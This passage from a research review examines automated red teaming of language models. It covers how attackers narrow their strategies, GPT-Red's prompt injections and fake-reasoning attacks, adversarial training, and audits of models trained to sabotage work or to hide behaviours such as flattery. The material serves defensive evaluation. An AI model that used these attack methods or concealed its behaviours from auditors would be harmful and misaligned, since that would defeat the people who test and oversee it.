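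The mix of strategies changed too. Fictional and hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while requests for the content in another format fell from 53% to 16%. Hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes at the end of one run, but in another the final successes were spread over four families of strategy. Both runs had lost about the same amount of variety, so attacks can also become more alike within each family.

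*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compares three training runs, called arms, to find out why attackers settle on a few kinds of attack. One arm repeats the original set-up, another differs only in never retraining the target, and the third differs only in halving the attacker's learning rate. Success rates in the table are for attacks on the original, untrained target.

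| | Target retrained | Target frozen | Target retrained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retained at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

An attacker can settle on a few kinds of attack even when the target isn't learning to refuse the others. The attacker facing the frozen target narrowed first, and retraining the target seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six iterations without preventing it.

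The gap at iteration 12 probably overstates the effect. The three runs in the earlier study used the same set-up as the arm with a retrained target but retained 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at that point, so that arm's 0.891 was unusually high. The retrained and frozen arms also had identical set-ups for the first two iterations, before any retraining, yet their retention already differed by 0.16.

At iteration 12, the attacker trained at half the learning rate had kept its variety mainly because it had learned so little, so this result doesn't show that halving the rate is a remedy. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.93 with the retrained target, 0.68 with the frozen one and 0.75 at half the learning rate. Each average comes from at most four checkpoints.

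Tava's records suggest that trained attackers settle on a few kinds of attack because a reward for success alone favours staying close to attacks that have already worked. In all 72 updates of the earlier study, including the first, successful attacks were more alike than the attacker's output as a whole. In the new runs, an attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. This difference was almost the same in all three arms over iterations 2 to 12, and it didn't shrink noticeably after the target was retrained.

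In the last four iterations against the frozen target, between 80% and 92% of attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded 60% of the time late in that run. The attacker had largely stopped producing other attacks, even though they still succeeded 47% of the time.

Several other suspected causes mattered little. Each update used at most 512 attacks, but these were as varied as the full set they came from. A few updates were extremely large, but the arm with half the learning rate had only small updates and still lost 30% of its variety. Attacks grew longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, but correcting for length raised retention at iteration 24 by only 0.05 to 0.14.

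The explanation is still tentative. Tava didn't change the reward or measure whether rewarding a particular attack made it more likely. In the earlier runs, strategy families that were overrepresented among the successes did not reliably become more common in the next iteration. The judge was a single classifier, so some attacks could appear more successful because of bias in the classifier rather than a weakness in the target. The two studies had six runs in total, all with the same attacker and target models, and each of the two altered settings was run only once.

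*David vs. Goliath* (2026) found that a trained attacker's methods narrowed even when a program could check whether an attack worked, which makes a judge's preferences a less likely cause. The attacker, Slingshot, has no tools and tries to get an AI agent to use one in a prohibited way. It learned without example attacks and could have used persuasion over several messages, but its attacks tended to converge on short patterns that read like instructions. Slingshot succeeded on 67% of very difficult held-out tasks against a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A tester who saw only these attacks would learn little about whether persuasion would also work on the agent.

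### Rewarding attacks that look different

An obvious remedy is to add a reward for variety. Suppose a developer could identify every kind of attack and add a bonus of −λ log π(k), which grows as kind k becomes rarer. The best attacker would then write kind k in proportion to

π₀(k)^(β/(β+λ)) × exp(r(k) / (β+λ)).

In the earlier example where A and B always succeed, setting λ to 0.2, equal to β, shrinks A's lead over B from a hundredfold to tenfold. B rises to about 7% of the output and A falls to 74%. But 18% of attacks now fail, compared with 6% without the bonus. A tester who plans to draw hundreds of attacks should usually accept the extra failures in exchange for more attacks of type B.

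Developers can't directly observe what kind of attack was used, so they reward something easier to measure. In 2024, *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* added a reward for novelty, and Beutel and colleagues rewarded attacks that differed from past ones. According to Song and colleagues, Beutel's method removes the forbidden request from the embeddings before comparing attacks. The attacker then can't earn the reward just by making a different request, but it can still do so by changing the wording.

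An attacker has reason to reword a working attack, because the paraphrase will often work too, whereas a new strategy may fail. Rewarding embedding distance does little to offset this. Song and colleagues found that switching strategy on the same request can add as little as 0.07 to the distance. At that distance, if the new strategy succeeds 10 percentage points less often, the reward must weight distance about 1.5 times as heavily as success before switching increases the total reward. Adding irrelevant text might increase the distance by the same amount without reducing success, and RL-Hammer's attacker behaved this way.

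A reward based on wording can fail completely to detect the problem. In Tava's follow-up, the average distance between attacks on the same behaviour, measured by shared three-word sequences, was 0.95 out of 1 at the first iteration. It stayed within 4% of that value throughout, while the embedding measure fell by almost half in two of the three arms. A bonus for using different word sequences would therefore have stayed near its maximum.

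Some methods also reduce the pressure to explore once the attacker finds an attack that works. He et al. point out that PISmith gives a bonus for unpredictable wording but cuts it to a small value when the average success rate passes a threshold. The attacker gains the most from repeating itself at that point.

Padmakumar and colleagues got mixed results from a diversity reward for their general-purpose attacker. They collected attacks from the untrained model, then rewarded the attacker during training for writing attacks unlike those. When they trained against Qwen3-8B for one pass through the data, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals but more often on unfamiliar ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than the untrained model's. They then added the same reward to their best set-up, which used a Gemma model as the target and three passes through the data.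 Training collapsed, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on goals it had trained on.

The researchers gave success and diversity equal weight. They suggest that further tuning might prevent the collapse, but they lacked the computing power to try it. Each result comes from a single run. Their reward also compares new attacks with the untrained model's output rather than with each other, so an attacker that found one unusual trick could repeat it and earn the diversity bonus every time. When the researchers read the attacks from the diversity-trained models, they couldn't identify any new features.

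But variety and success don't always conflict. The attackers that Padmakumar and colleagues trained without the extra reward were, on average, slightly less varied than the untrained model, but the more successful ones tended to produce more varied successful attacks.

### Rewarding new strategies

He and colleagues avoid rewarding paraphrases by building the dictionary of strategies described earlier into PIPETTE-Red's reward. If E is the dictionary's rating for an injection, from 0 to 1, the attacker earns

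strategy reward = success × (1 − E),

where success is 1 or 0. A paraphrase of a known attack has an E near 1 and earns almost nothing. A strange injection that fails also earns nothing.

The dictionary has to change during training, or the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and keep repeating it. He and colleagues rebuild the dictionary at regular intervals, adding only injections that the current version explains poorly. They keep the old entries so that the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier strategy.

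The strategy reward did not reduce the number of tasks the attacker could break. Over training on 560 tasks, PIPETTE-Red succeeded at least once on 70.5% of them against a Qwen model, compared with 68.8% for PISmith and 33.4% for RL-Hammer. Against a Llama model, the figures were 41.1%, 27.3% and 25.2%. The methods also sample attacks differently, so the strategy reward may not account for the whole difference. The reward requires one language model call to describe each successful injection and another to grade it, which adds computation to training and gives the attacker a new grader to exploit.

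CoFiBreak, Song and colleagues' attacker, rewards variety at two levels. A language model labels each message in an attack with strategies from a fixed list. If p_k is the share of an attack's labels that name strategy k, and p̄_k is the average share across the effective attacks in its group, the main part of the strategy reward is

−Σ_k p_k log p̄_k.

Suppose 90% of a group's labels are for fictional framing and 10% are for gradual escalation. An attack that uses only fictional framing scores 0.11, while one that uses only escalation scores 2.3. The full formula also subtracts a smaller term to discourage attacks that mix many strategies.

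The second reward increases with the distance between the attacks' embeddings, which are computed after removing the forbidden request from each attack. Each attack is compared with others in its group and with a store of attacks from earlier in training, so the attacker can't earn this reward by reusing the same persona or template under a different strategy label. Attacks must reach a minimum effectiveness score to earn either reward. Without that condition, as the previous section described, variety rose but success fell sharply.

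The most useful comparison is with SEMA, because CoFiBreak adopts SEMA's reward for effectiveness and adds the two diversity rewards. The figures below are the shares of AdvBench requests that each attacker broke within ten attempts. Both attackers trained only against Llama 3.1 8B.

| Target | SEMA | CoFiBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26.9% | 20.0% |

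CoFiBreak's diversity score was about twice SEMA's. The two had almost the same success rate on the training target, since SEMA already succeeded on nearly every request. CoFiBreak did much better on Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because a varied attacker is more likely to have learned something that works on an unfamiliar model. But variety during training doesn't guarantee success on a new target. On GPT-5-mini, CoFiBreak did worse than SEMA with these requests, though it did better with requests from another benchmark, HarmBench.

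In a smaller test with 30 requests and five attempts at each, CoFiBreak broke fewer requests as the weight of its diversity rewards increased: all 30 at a weight of 0.25, 28 at the standard 0.7 and 22 at 1.5. Removing the strategy reward reduced the diversity score from 0.259 to 0.235, while removing the distance reward reduced it to 0.177. The score itself measures distance between embeddings, so the larger drop doesn't show that the distance reward matters more for finding strategies.

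Song and colleagues put the cost of the extra judging at about $24 in API fees per training run. After training, CoFiBreak needs no judge and generates an attack in about 0.05 seconds. Its main limitation is that its list of strategies is fixed, so it can't identify a new one that appears during training. The distance reward might still encourage a new strategy, but only if that strategy also changes the embedding.

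### Preserving variety without changing the reward

Another option, which takes less compute, is to stop training earlier. In Tava's arm with a retrained target, the attacker had broken 24 of 26 test behaviours within eight attempts by iteration 8, and its diversity was still 11% above the starting level. By iteration 24 it broke all 26, but its diversity had fallen to 45% below the starting level. The later training mostly raised the success rate of single attempts, which matters less to a tester who can make many.

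The right moment to stop training varies between runs, so the developer has to measure diversity during training. A tester could also save several versions of the attacker and divide the budget between them. Strategies that disappeared late in training might still turn up in attacks from an earlier version.

Another approach keeps an archive of varied attacks. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, uses quality-diversity search, which can divide attacks into cells, for instance by strategy and subject, and keep the best attack found for each cell. A new attack competes only with the one already in its cell, so a very successful attack can't displace a weaker one in another cell.

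He and colleagues tested a search of this type, called Genetic, against models they had not hardened. They compared it with a tree search, allowing up to 248 attempts per task for Genetic and 250 for the tree search. Against a Llama model, Genetic succeeded on 17.5% of 40 tasks and the tree search on 7.5%. Against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, Genetic succeeded on 92.5% and the tree search on 50%. The two searches also differ in other ways, so the archive may not explain all of the gap. He and colleagues consider both impractical for generating thousands of attacks, because each new task requires a new search. An archive also can't preserve the difference between kinds of attack that its cells group together.

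A developer can instead choose the strategy for the attacker. Padmakumar and colleagues do this in part by naming one of the suggested disguises in each prompt to their attacker. They found that the attacks were likely to use the named disguise, which helped keep them varied.

With a fixed list of tactics, a bandit algorithm can decide which one to assign next. It keeps a running success rate for each tactic and balances using the best ones against trying the others. One common rule picks the tactic with the highest value of

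success rate + √(2 log N / n),

where N is the total number of attempts and n is the number made with that tactic. After 1,000 attempts, a tactic with 10 attempts gets a bonus of about 1.18, while one with 900 gets about 0.12. The neglected tactic therefore gets another try, even if all 10 of its attempts failed.

A bandit's records are separate from the attacker's weights, so further training can't erase them. But a standard bandit is designed to maximize the success rate, so it gradually concentrates on the most successful tactic. A tester who wants coverage has to reserve attempts for other tactics or reward the bandit for new failures. The bandit also can't choose a tactic that isn't on its list, and the attacker may no longer carry out a listed tactic well if it rarely practised that tactic during training.

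## Testing a model that was trained against the same attacker

Developers often use the attacks they find for adversarial training. They expose the target to successful attacks, reward it for resisting them, and run the attacker again. If the attacker now rarely succeeds, the target may have become more robust generally, or it may have learned to resist only the kinds of attacks this attacker tends to produce.

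The success rate alone can't distinguish these cases. If a share a_k of the attacker's output is of kind k, and the target fails on a share f_k of those attacks, then

ASR = Σ_k a_k f_k.

Training lowers f_k mainly for the kinds that the attacker writes often, because most of the training examples are of those kinds. The kinds that the attacker rarely writes add almost nothing to the sum, however badly the target handles them.

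Suppose there are ten kinds of attack and a target fails on 20% of attacks of each kind. One attacker uses two of the kinds for 95% of its attacks and the other eight for the remaining 5%. If training makes the target immune to those two kinds and changes nothing else, this attacker's success rate falls from 20% to 1%. The success rate of an attacker that uses all ten kinds equally often falls only to 16%. Trained attackers tend to settle on a few kinds of attack, so the first attacker is more realistic.

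### Image classifiers that resisted only one attack

The clearest example comes from image classifiers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes an attack in a single step. It calculates how each pixel affects the classifier's loss, then moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y)),

where x is the image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, but never moves a pixel more than ε from its original value. FGSM needs only one gradient, so training on its attacks is much cheaper.

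In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained the same network in three ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table shows each version's accuracy on test images.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
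| On PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM classified FGSM's images more accurately than the originals, because FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its changes and the network had learned to recover the label from those changes. But it misclassified essentially every image under PGD. A tester who used only FGSM would have ranked this network far above the one trained on PGD.

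Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018) explain how this happens in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image. During training, the network's loss surface can come to bend so sharply around each image that this gradient is a poor guide for the attack. FGSM then produces weak attacks, so the network isn't trained to withstand strong ones. On an ImageNet classifier with single-step adversarial training, a single-step attack caused an error rate of about 27%. Adding a small random step before calculating the gradient raised it to about 65%.

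Single-step training doesn't always fail, so the choice of test matters even more. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained several CIFAR-10 networks on variations of FGSM. With the standard version, accuracy under PGD was 0%. Starting from a random point near the image and choosing a suitable step size raised it to about 46%, as good as training on PGD. A larger step size brought it back to 0%. All three networks classified between 83% and 87% of unaltered images correctly, so ordinary accuracy could not be used to detect the failures. The collapse could also happen within a single pass through the training data.

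Researchers responded with standard sets of attacks that work in different ways. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the best known, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, a search for the smallest change that alters the classification, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, so a network can't pass by distorting its gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, found lower robustness than the developers had claimed, often by more than 10%.

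AutoAttack is meant as a minimum test, because a defence can still have a weakness that none of its four attacks exploits. An equivalent for language models would be harder to build. Every attack in AutoAttack searches the same small region around an image, but text attacks have no agreed boundary, and a new attack may use a strategy that nobody thought to include in the test.

### Training attacker and defender together

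Another response is to keep changing the attacker. In self-play, the attacker and the defender train together, each learning from the other's latest version. Liu, Jiang and colleagues developed a version called Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both roles (*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, 2025). The model rewrites a request to disguise it, as the attacker, and then answers the rewritten request, as the defender. A separate classifier scores the result. Half of the original requests are harmless, so that the defender doesn't learn to refuse everything.

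The argument for the method comes from game theory. Let r(x, y) be the reward for giving response y to prompt x, on a scale from −1 to 1. The defender tries to raise the reward, the attacker tries to lower it, and a plain refusal earns 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender can always refuse everything, so its average reward at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker could send it every time and push the average below 0. No such prompt can exist at equilibrium, so the defender responds safely to every possible input.

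The proof assumes that the attacker will use any prompt that works. A real attacker learns only from the prompts it writes, so training can stall with an effective attack still untried. Training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and even at equilibrium, "safe" means only that the reward model judges the responses safe. Liu and colleagues also added rewards and fine-tuning that the theorem doesn't cover.

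Self-play should encourage variety because a trick stops earning rewards once the defender learns to resist it. In the experiments, self-play produced attacks about a fifth more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. But a changing defender wasn't enough to ensure variety, since the self-play attacker that couldn't reason privately before writing produced the least diverse attacks of all.

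An attacker could also return to earlier attacks once the defender no longer resists them. Wallace and colleagues tested for this in small self-play experiments at OpenAI by pairing attackers and defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, so they seemed to be accumulating skills rather than only adapting to the latest defender.

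Liu and colleagues tested their defenders on WildJailbreak, a public set of disguised harmful requests. The table shows how often those requests succeeded.

| Defender's training | Reinforcement learning only | With added conversation training |
|---|---|---|
| Against a fixed set of attacks | 69.5% | 43.2% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 24.0% |

The defenders trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly safe against those attacks, much like the image classifiers trained on FGSM. Defenders trained through self-play failed less often, though perhaps partly because they were more cautious. With conversation training, the self-play defender complied with 80.6% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 89.4% for the defender trained on fixed attacks.

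The self-play attacker's success rate also fell as its defender improved, so its final value would have been a poor guide to the 24% of WildJailbreak requests that still worked. Because the attacker and defender shared one set of weights, the attacker sometimes refused to write attacks as the model became safer. A tester who reused that attacker could mistake its refusals for the target's resistance.

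### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026. GPT-Red's main task is prompt injection, getting a model to follow instructions from someone who has no authority to give them. In a direct injection, a user tries to override instructions from the system or its developer. Like PIPETTE-Red, GPT-Red also writes indirect injections, which reach the target through material the target reads while working.

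Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. They call their training run the largest published one devoted to safety. For indirect injections, each round of training works as follows.

1. The system selects an ordinary task, such as browsing, answering email or coding, and a defender model to carry it out. It gives GPT-Red a malicious goal, such as sending private data to an outsider.
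2. It interrupts the defender at a point where it is about to read outside material, and lets GPT-Red edit one part of that material.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and revises them. It can see what the defender did and often how probable each token was, and it can write programs that test many variations.
4. GPT-Red submits one attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that change anything a real outsider couldn't control, and those earn no reward.
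5. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the user's task. Both models then update their weights.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the team trained it against many defenders that were robust in different ways. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses.

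After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Earlier versions had contributed to every production model since at least GPT-5.3.

### Evidence that GPT-Red is a strong attacker

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios that had not appeared in its training, taken from a 2025 contest in which people had tried indirect injections. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for the human testers.

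Part of the gap between GPT-Red and the humans comes from feedback and repeated attempts rather than training. An ordinary GPT-5.5 model did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better when it could query the target and revise, though still worse than GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find new scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

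GPT-Red's attacks also worked against an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order another expensive item to sell at that price, and cancel a customer's order.

GPT-Red is weaker on attacks it had less training on. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that it struggles with attacks that require a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would find easy, and that it isn't yet very good with images. It also had less training on jailbreaks, which try to get forbidden content from the model rather than hijack its task. OpenAI still uses human testers, and sometimes has GPT-Red generate variations of an attack that a person found.

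### How well GPT-5.6 resists different attacks

In the best-known result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a much higher rate for indirect injections, taken from an August update to OpenAI's documentation. All the figures in the table come from OpenAI's own tests. Some sources specify Sol, while others refer only to GPT-5.6.

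| Attacks | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Fake reasoning attacks | about 4% | Wallace and colleagues |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | under 23% | MIT Technology Review |
| Human injections from the 2025 contest | 0% | Wallace and colleagues |

The indirect rate is about 75 times the direct one, even though the same attacker generated the attacks for both. OpenAI selected the attacks behind the under-23% figure for their strength, so the figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-Red succeeds. More than 90% of those attacks had worked on GPT-5, so GPT-5.6 had clearly improved, but it was still vulnerable to some attacks from the model that had helped train it.

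Fake reasoning attacks imitate the target's working notes so that the target treats the attacker's text as its own conclusions. An early version of GPT-Red discovered these attacks, and they succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Researchers outside OpenAI found a very similar attack around the same time. People can evidently find some of the same attacks as GPT-Red, so resistance to GPT-Red offers at least some protection against human attackers.

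OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5.6 could resist attacks it hadn't trained on. It trained the model on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and saved the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and excluded agentic coding from training. By the end of training, GPT-5.6 defended itself between just over 50% and 89% of the time on these tests. Some of the recorded failures may not be real, because the tests contain grading errors and ambiguous tasks.

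These results are good evidence that GPT-5.6 learned more than a list of particular attacks. But testing on held-out attacks or tasks is weaker than testing against a held-out attacker. On an unfamiliar coding task, GPT-Red may still use strategies that GPT-5.6 learned to resist elsewhere.

The human injections came from different attackers, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. But people wrote them for earlier models and couldn't revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. GPT-Red could revise its attacks on GPT-5.6, but its weights had stopped changing before GPT-5.6 trained against it. If OpenAI continued training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6, the new success rate would show how much of GPT-5.6's resistance was specific to the earlier version of GPT-Red.

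Independent evidence on prompt injection is scarce. TechRepublic noted in August that outside tests were still needed to show how far OpenAI's results apply elsewhere. Outside evidence does exist on jailbreaks. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's documentation records that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

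In August, OpenAI released an updated version of Sol for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the updated model performed about as well as recent predecessors against jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. This would be expected if adversarial training helped mainly against the kinds of attack GPT-Red was trained on. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model was a new version and OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting.

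### What 0.05% means over many attempts

If each direct injection had an independent 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 39% (1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 0.39). At 3.77% per attempt, it would be about 32% after ten attempts and 98% after 100. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* similarly notes that, at the indirect rate, a sizable number of attacks would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

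The assumption of independence is doubtful, partly because the rate is an average over many scenarios and can hide large differences between them. If GPT-Red succeeded on 10% of attempts in one of 200 scenarios and never in the others, the average would still be 0.05%, but 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario would have only a 0.5% chance of producing a success. A real attacker who tried enough scenarios, rather than picking one at random, would eventually find the weak one and could keep attacking it.

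Attempts can also influence each other. GPT-Red revises its attacks after seeing the target's responses, so a later attempt may have a better chance than an earlier one. But if it keeps revising an idea that can't work, 1,000 attempts may provide little more information than a few. Outside attackers also share what they find. After one person publishes a working injection, someone else's next attempt may have a far higher chance of success than 0.05%.

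Even a correct calculation would apply only to attacks like GPT-Red's.

### Keeping an attacker out of training

The remedy is to reserve at least one attacker for testing and never train the target on its attacks. Suppose the success rate of the attacker used in training falls from 60% to 1%. If the reserved attacker's rate falls from 40% to 4%, most of the improvement is general. If it falls only to 35%, the target has mostly learned to resist the kinds of attacks the first attacker produces.

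Wong, Rice and Kolter used a version of this check that needs little compute. While training a network on FGSM, they regularly tested it with PGD on a small batch of images and stopped training if its accuracy dropped sharply. With the standard version of FGSM, stopping in time left the network with about 39% accuracy under PGD instead of 0%.

For language models, the reserved attacker should differ from the training attacker in more than its random seed. Two attackers that start from the same model and train on the same tasks may learn the same kinds of attack. Using a different base model, a different training method or an outside team makes the test more informative. The reserved attacker also has to be strong, so the developer should retrain it against the finished target, as with any attacker reused on a new release, but should not use its attacks to train the target further.

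Building a second attacker can be expensive. One on the scale of GPT-Red would need another training run comparable to that of a production model, and OpenAI's researchers told MIT Technology Review that they had worked on GPT-Red for more than a year. A smaller attacker, or a search with a capable general-purpose model, costs far less. But if the smaller attacker was weak to begin with, its failure against the hardened target adds little evidence that the target is robust.

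Reserving attacks for testing also leaves the target somewhat less protected, because it can't learn from them. OpenAI has GPT-Red generate variations on human attacks, which is useful for hardening, but once the target trains on those variations, the original attack is no longer an independent test.

A reserved attacker also becomes a weaker test with repeated use. If it finds a serious failure, the developer can hardly release the model without a repair, and training on the attack turns the reserved attacker into another training attacker. Using only its scores has the same effect more slowly, because choosing whichever of ten candidate models does best against it favours models that happen to resist its particular kinds of attack. After enough repairs and comparisons, the developer needs a new attacker for the next test.

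## How often an attacker misses failures that exist

An attacker kept out of training can still miss failures, so a tester needs to know how often it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. One way to measure how often an attacker misses failures is to test it on failures known to exist and count how many it finds. As with a medical test, the share it finds is its sensitivity, and one minus that share is its miss rate.

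Finding a failure takes two steps. The attacker has to write an input that triggers it, and the judge has to recognise the response as a failure. So

sensitivity = P(attacker triggers the failure) × P(judge recognises it once triggered).

Suppose an attacker triggers 60% of a target's failures within its budget, and the judge recognises 80% of those. The test's sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so it misses 52% of the failures. A perfect judge would raise the sensitivity only to 60%, while a perfect attacker would raise it to 80%, so the tester should improve the attacker first.

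Extra attempts make the attacker more likely to trigger a failure, but may not make the judge more likely to recognise it. If a fifth of the failures are of a type the judge never recognises, sensitivity can't rise above 80%, however many attacks the tester sends.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, warn against counting a response as a failed attack when the scorer couldn't evaluate it, because this tends to hide the most evasive and severe responses.

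Sensitivity depends on the whole test, not only on the attacker. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that the rate at which a procedure elicits harm depends on the model, the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling together. A tester should therefore measure sensitivity with the same judge and budget as in the release test.

### An audit that triggered three failures and reported one

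The two factors diverged in a test at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work inside the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They ran Anthropic's automated auditing agent on these three models and two benign ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts.

The agent triggered sabotage in all three saboteurs, but its summary reports and average scores exposed only one. The scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. Combining thousands of transcripts obscured it, because all five models, including the benign ones, often misbehaved in minor ways. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

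Three models are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, since an audit that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. These saboteurs also had no training in concealment.

### Planted failures

Treutlein and colleagues knew what the faults were because they had built them. In an earlier blind auditing game, Anthropic had likewise trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it. Three of the four found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer. An automated attacker can start fresh each time, so researchers can estimate how often it misses the same fault.

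The number of planted faults limits the precision of the estimate. An attacker that finds 18 of 30 has an estimated sensitivity of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 77%. Even if it finds all 30, its miss rate on faults of that kind could plausibly be as high as 10%.

The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as finding a fault. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition whose organisers planted 1,000 trigger phrases in a language model. Each phrase made the model produce one of 100 target texts. The entrants received all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

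The winning team used a version of GCG. Its inputs made the model produce nearly the right texts, scoring 0.987 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. But the inputs scored only 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers, about what random sentences of the same kind would score. The search had found other inputs that produced the same outputs. This attacker was therefore extremely sensitive for testing whether the model can produce a forbidden text, but close to useless for finding a backdoor that someone has hidden in the model.

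Planted triggers are sometimes easier to recover. *Competition Report* (2024) describes another backdoor contest, in which some teams came very close to the inserted strings and no team found a string that worked better. In the 2023 competition, by contrast, nearby inputs often worked better than the planted triggers, so a search was unlikely to settle on the triggers.

### AuditBench

AuditBench, the broadest of these tests, contains 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it and on invented documents that describe it.

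Many of these models would admit to the behaviour when asked. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates of about 9% for models trained on conversations and 51% for those trained on documents. They therefore trained the models not to confess, first with ordinary fine-tuning on conversations in which the model reveals nothing. A second method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalises examples of confessions and worked better.

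The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each set of tools. The table gives some of the success rates across all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Target continues raw text, from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
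| Target writes the user's messages, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Most of the gain from the best tool came from models trained on documents, where its success rate was above 80%. Asking a model to continue raw text may reproduce the documents that planted the behaviour. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and hardened with KTO, the average success rate was 22.2%, so an audit would have missed the hidden behaviour about four times in five. Nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat on these models, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

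The agent missed some of these behaviours because it never triggered them. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely claimed to be one, so it saw nothing unusual. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. The agent missed other behaviours because it didn't recognise them. Another model grew drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The transcripts described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

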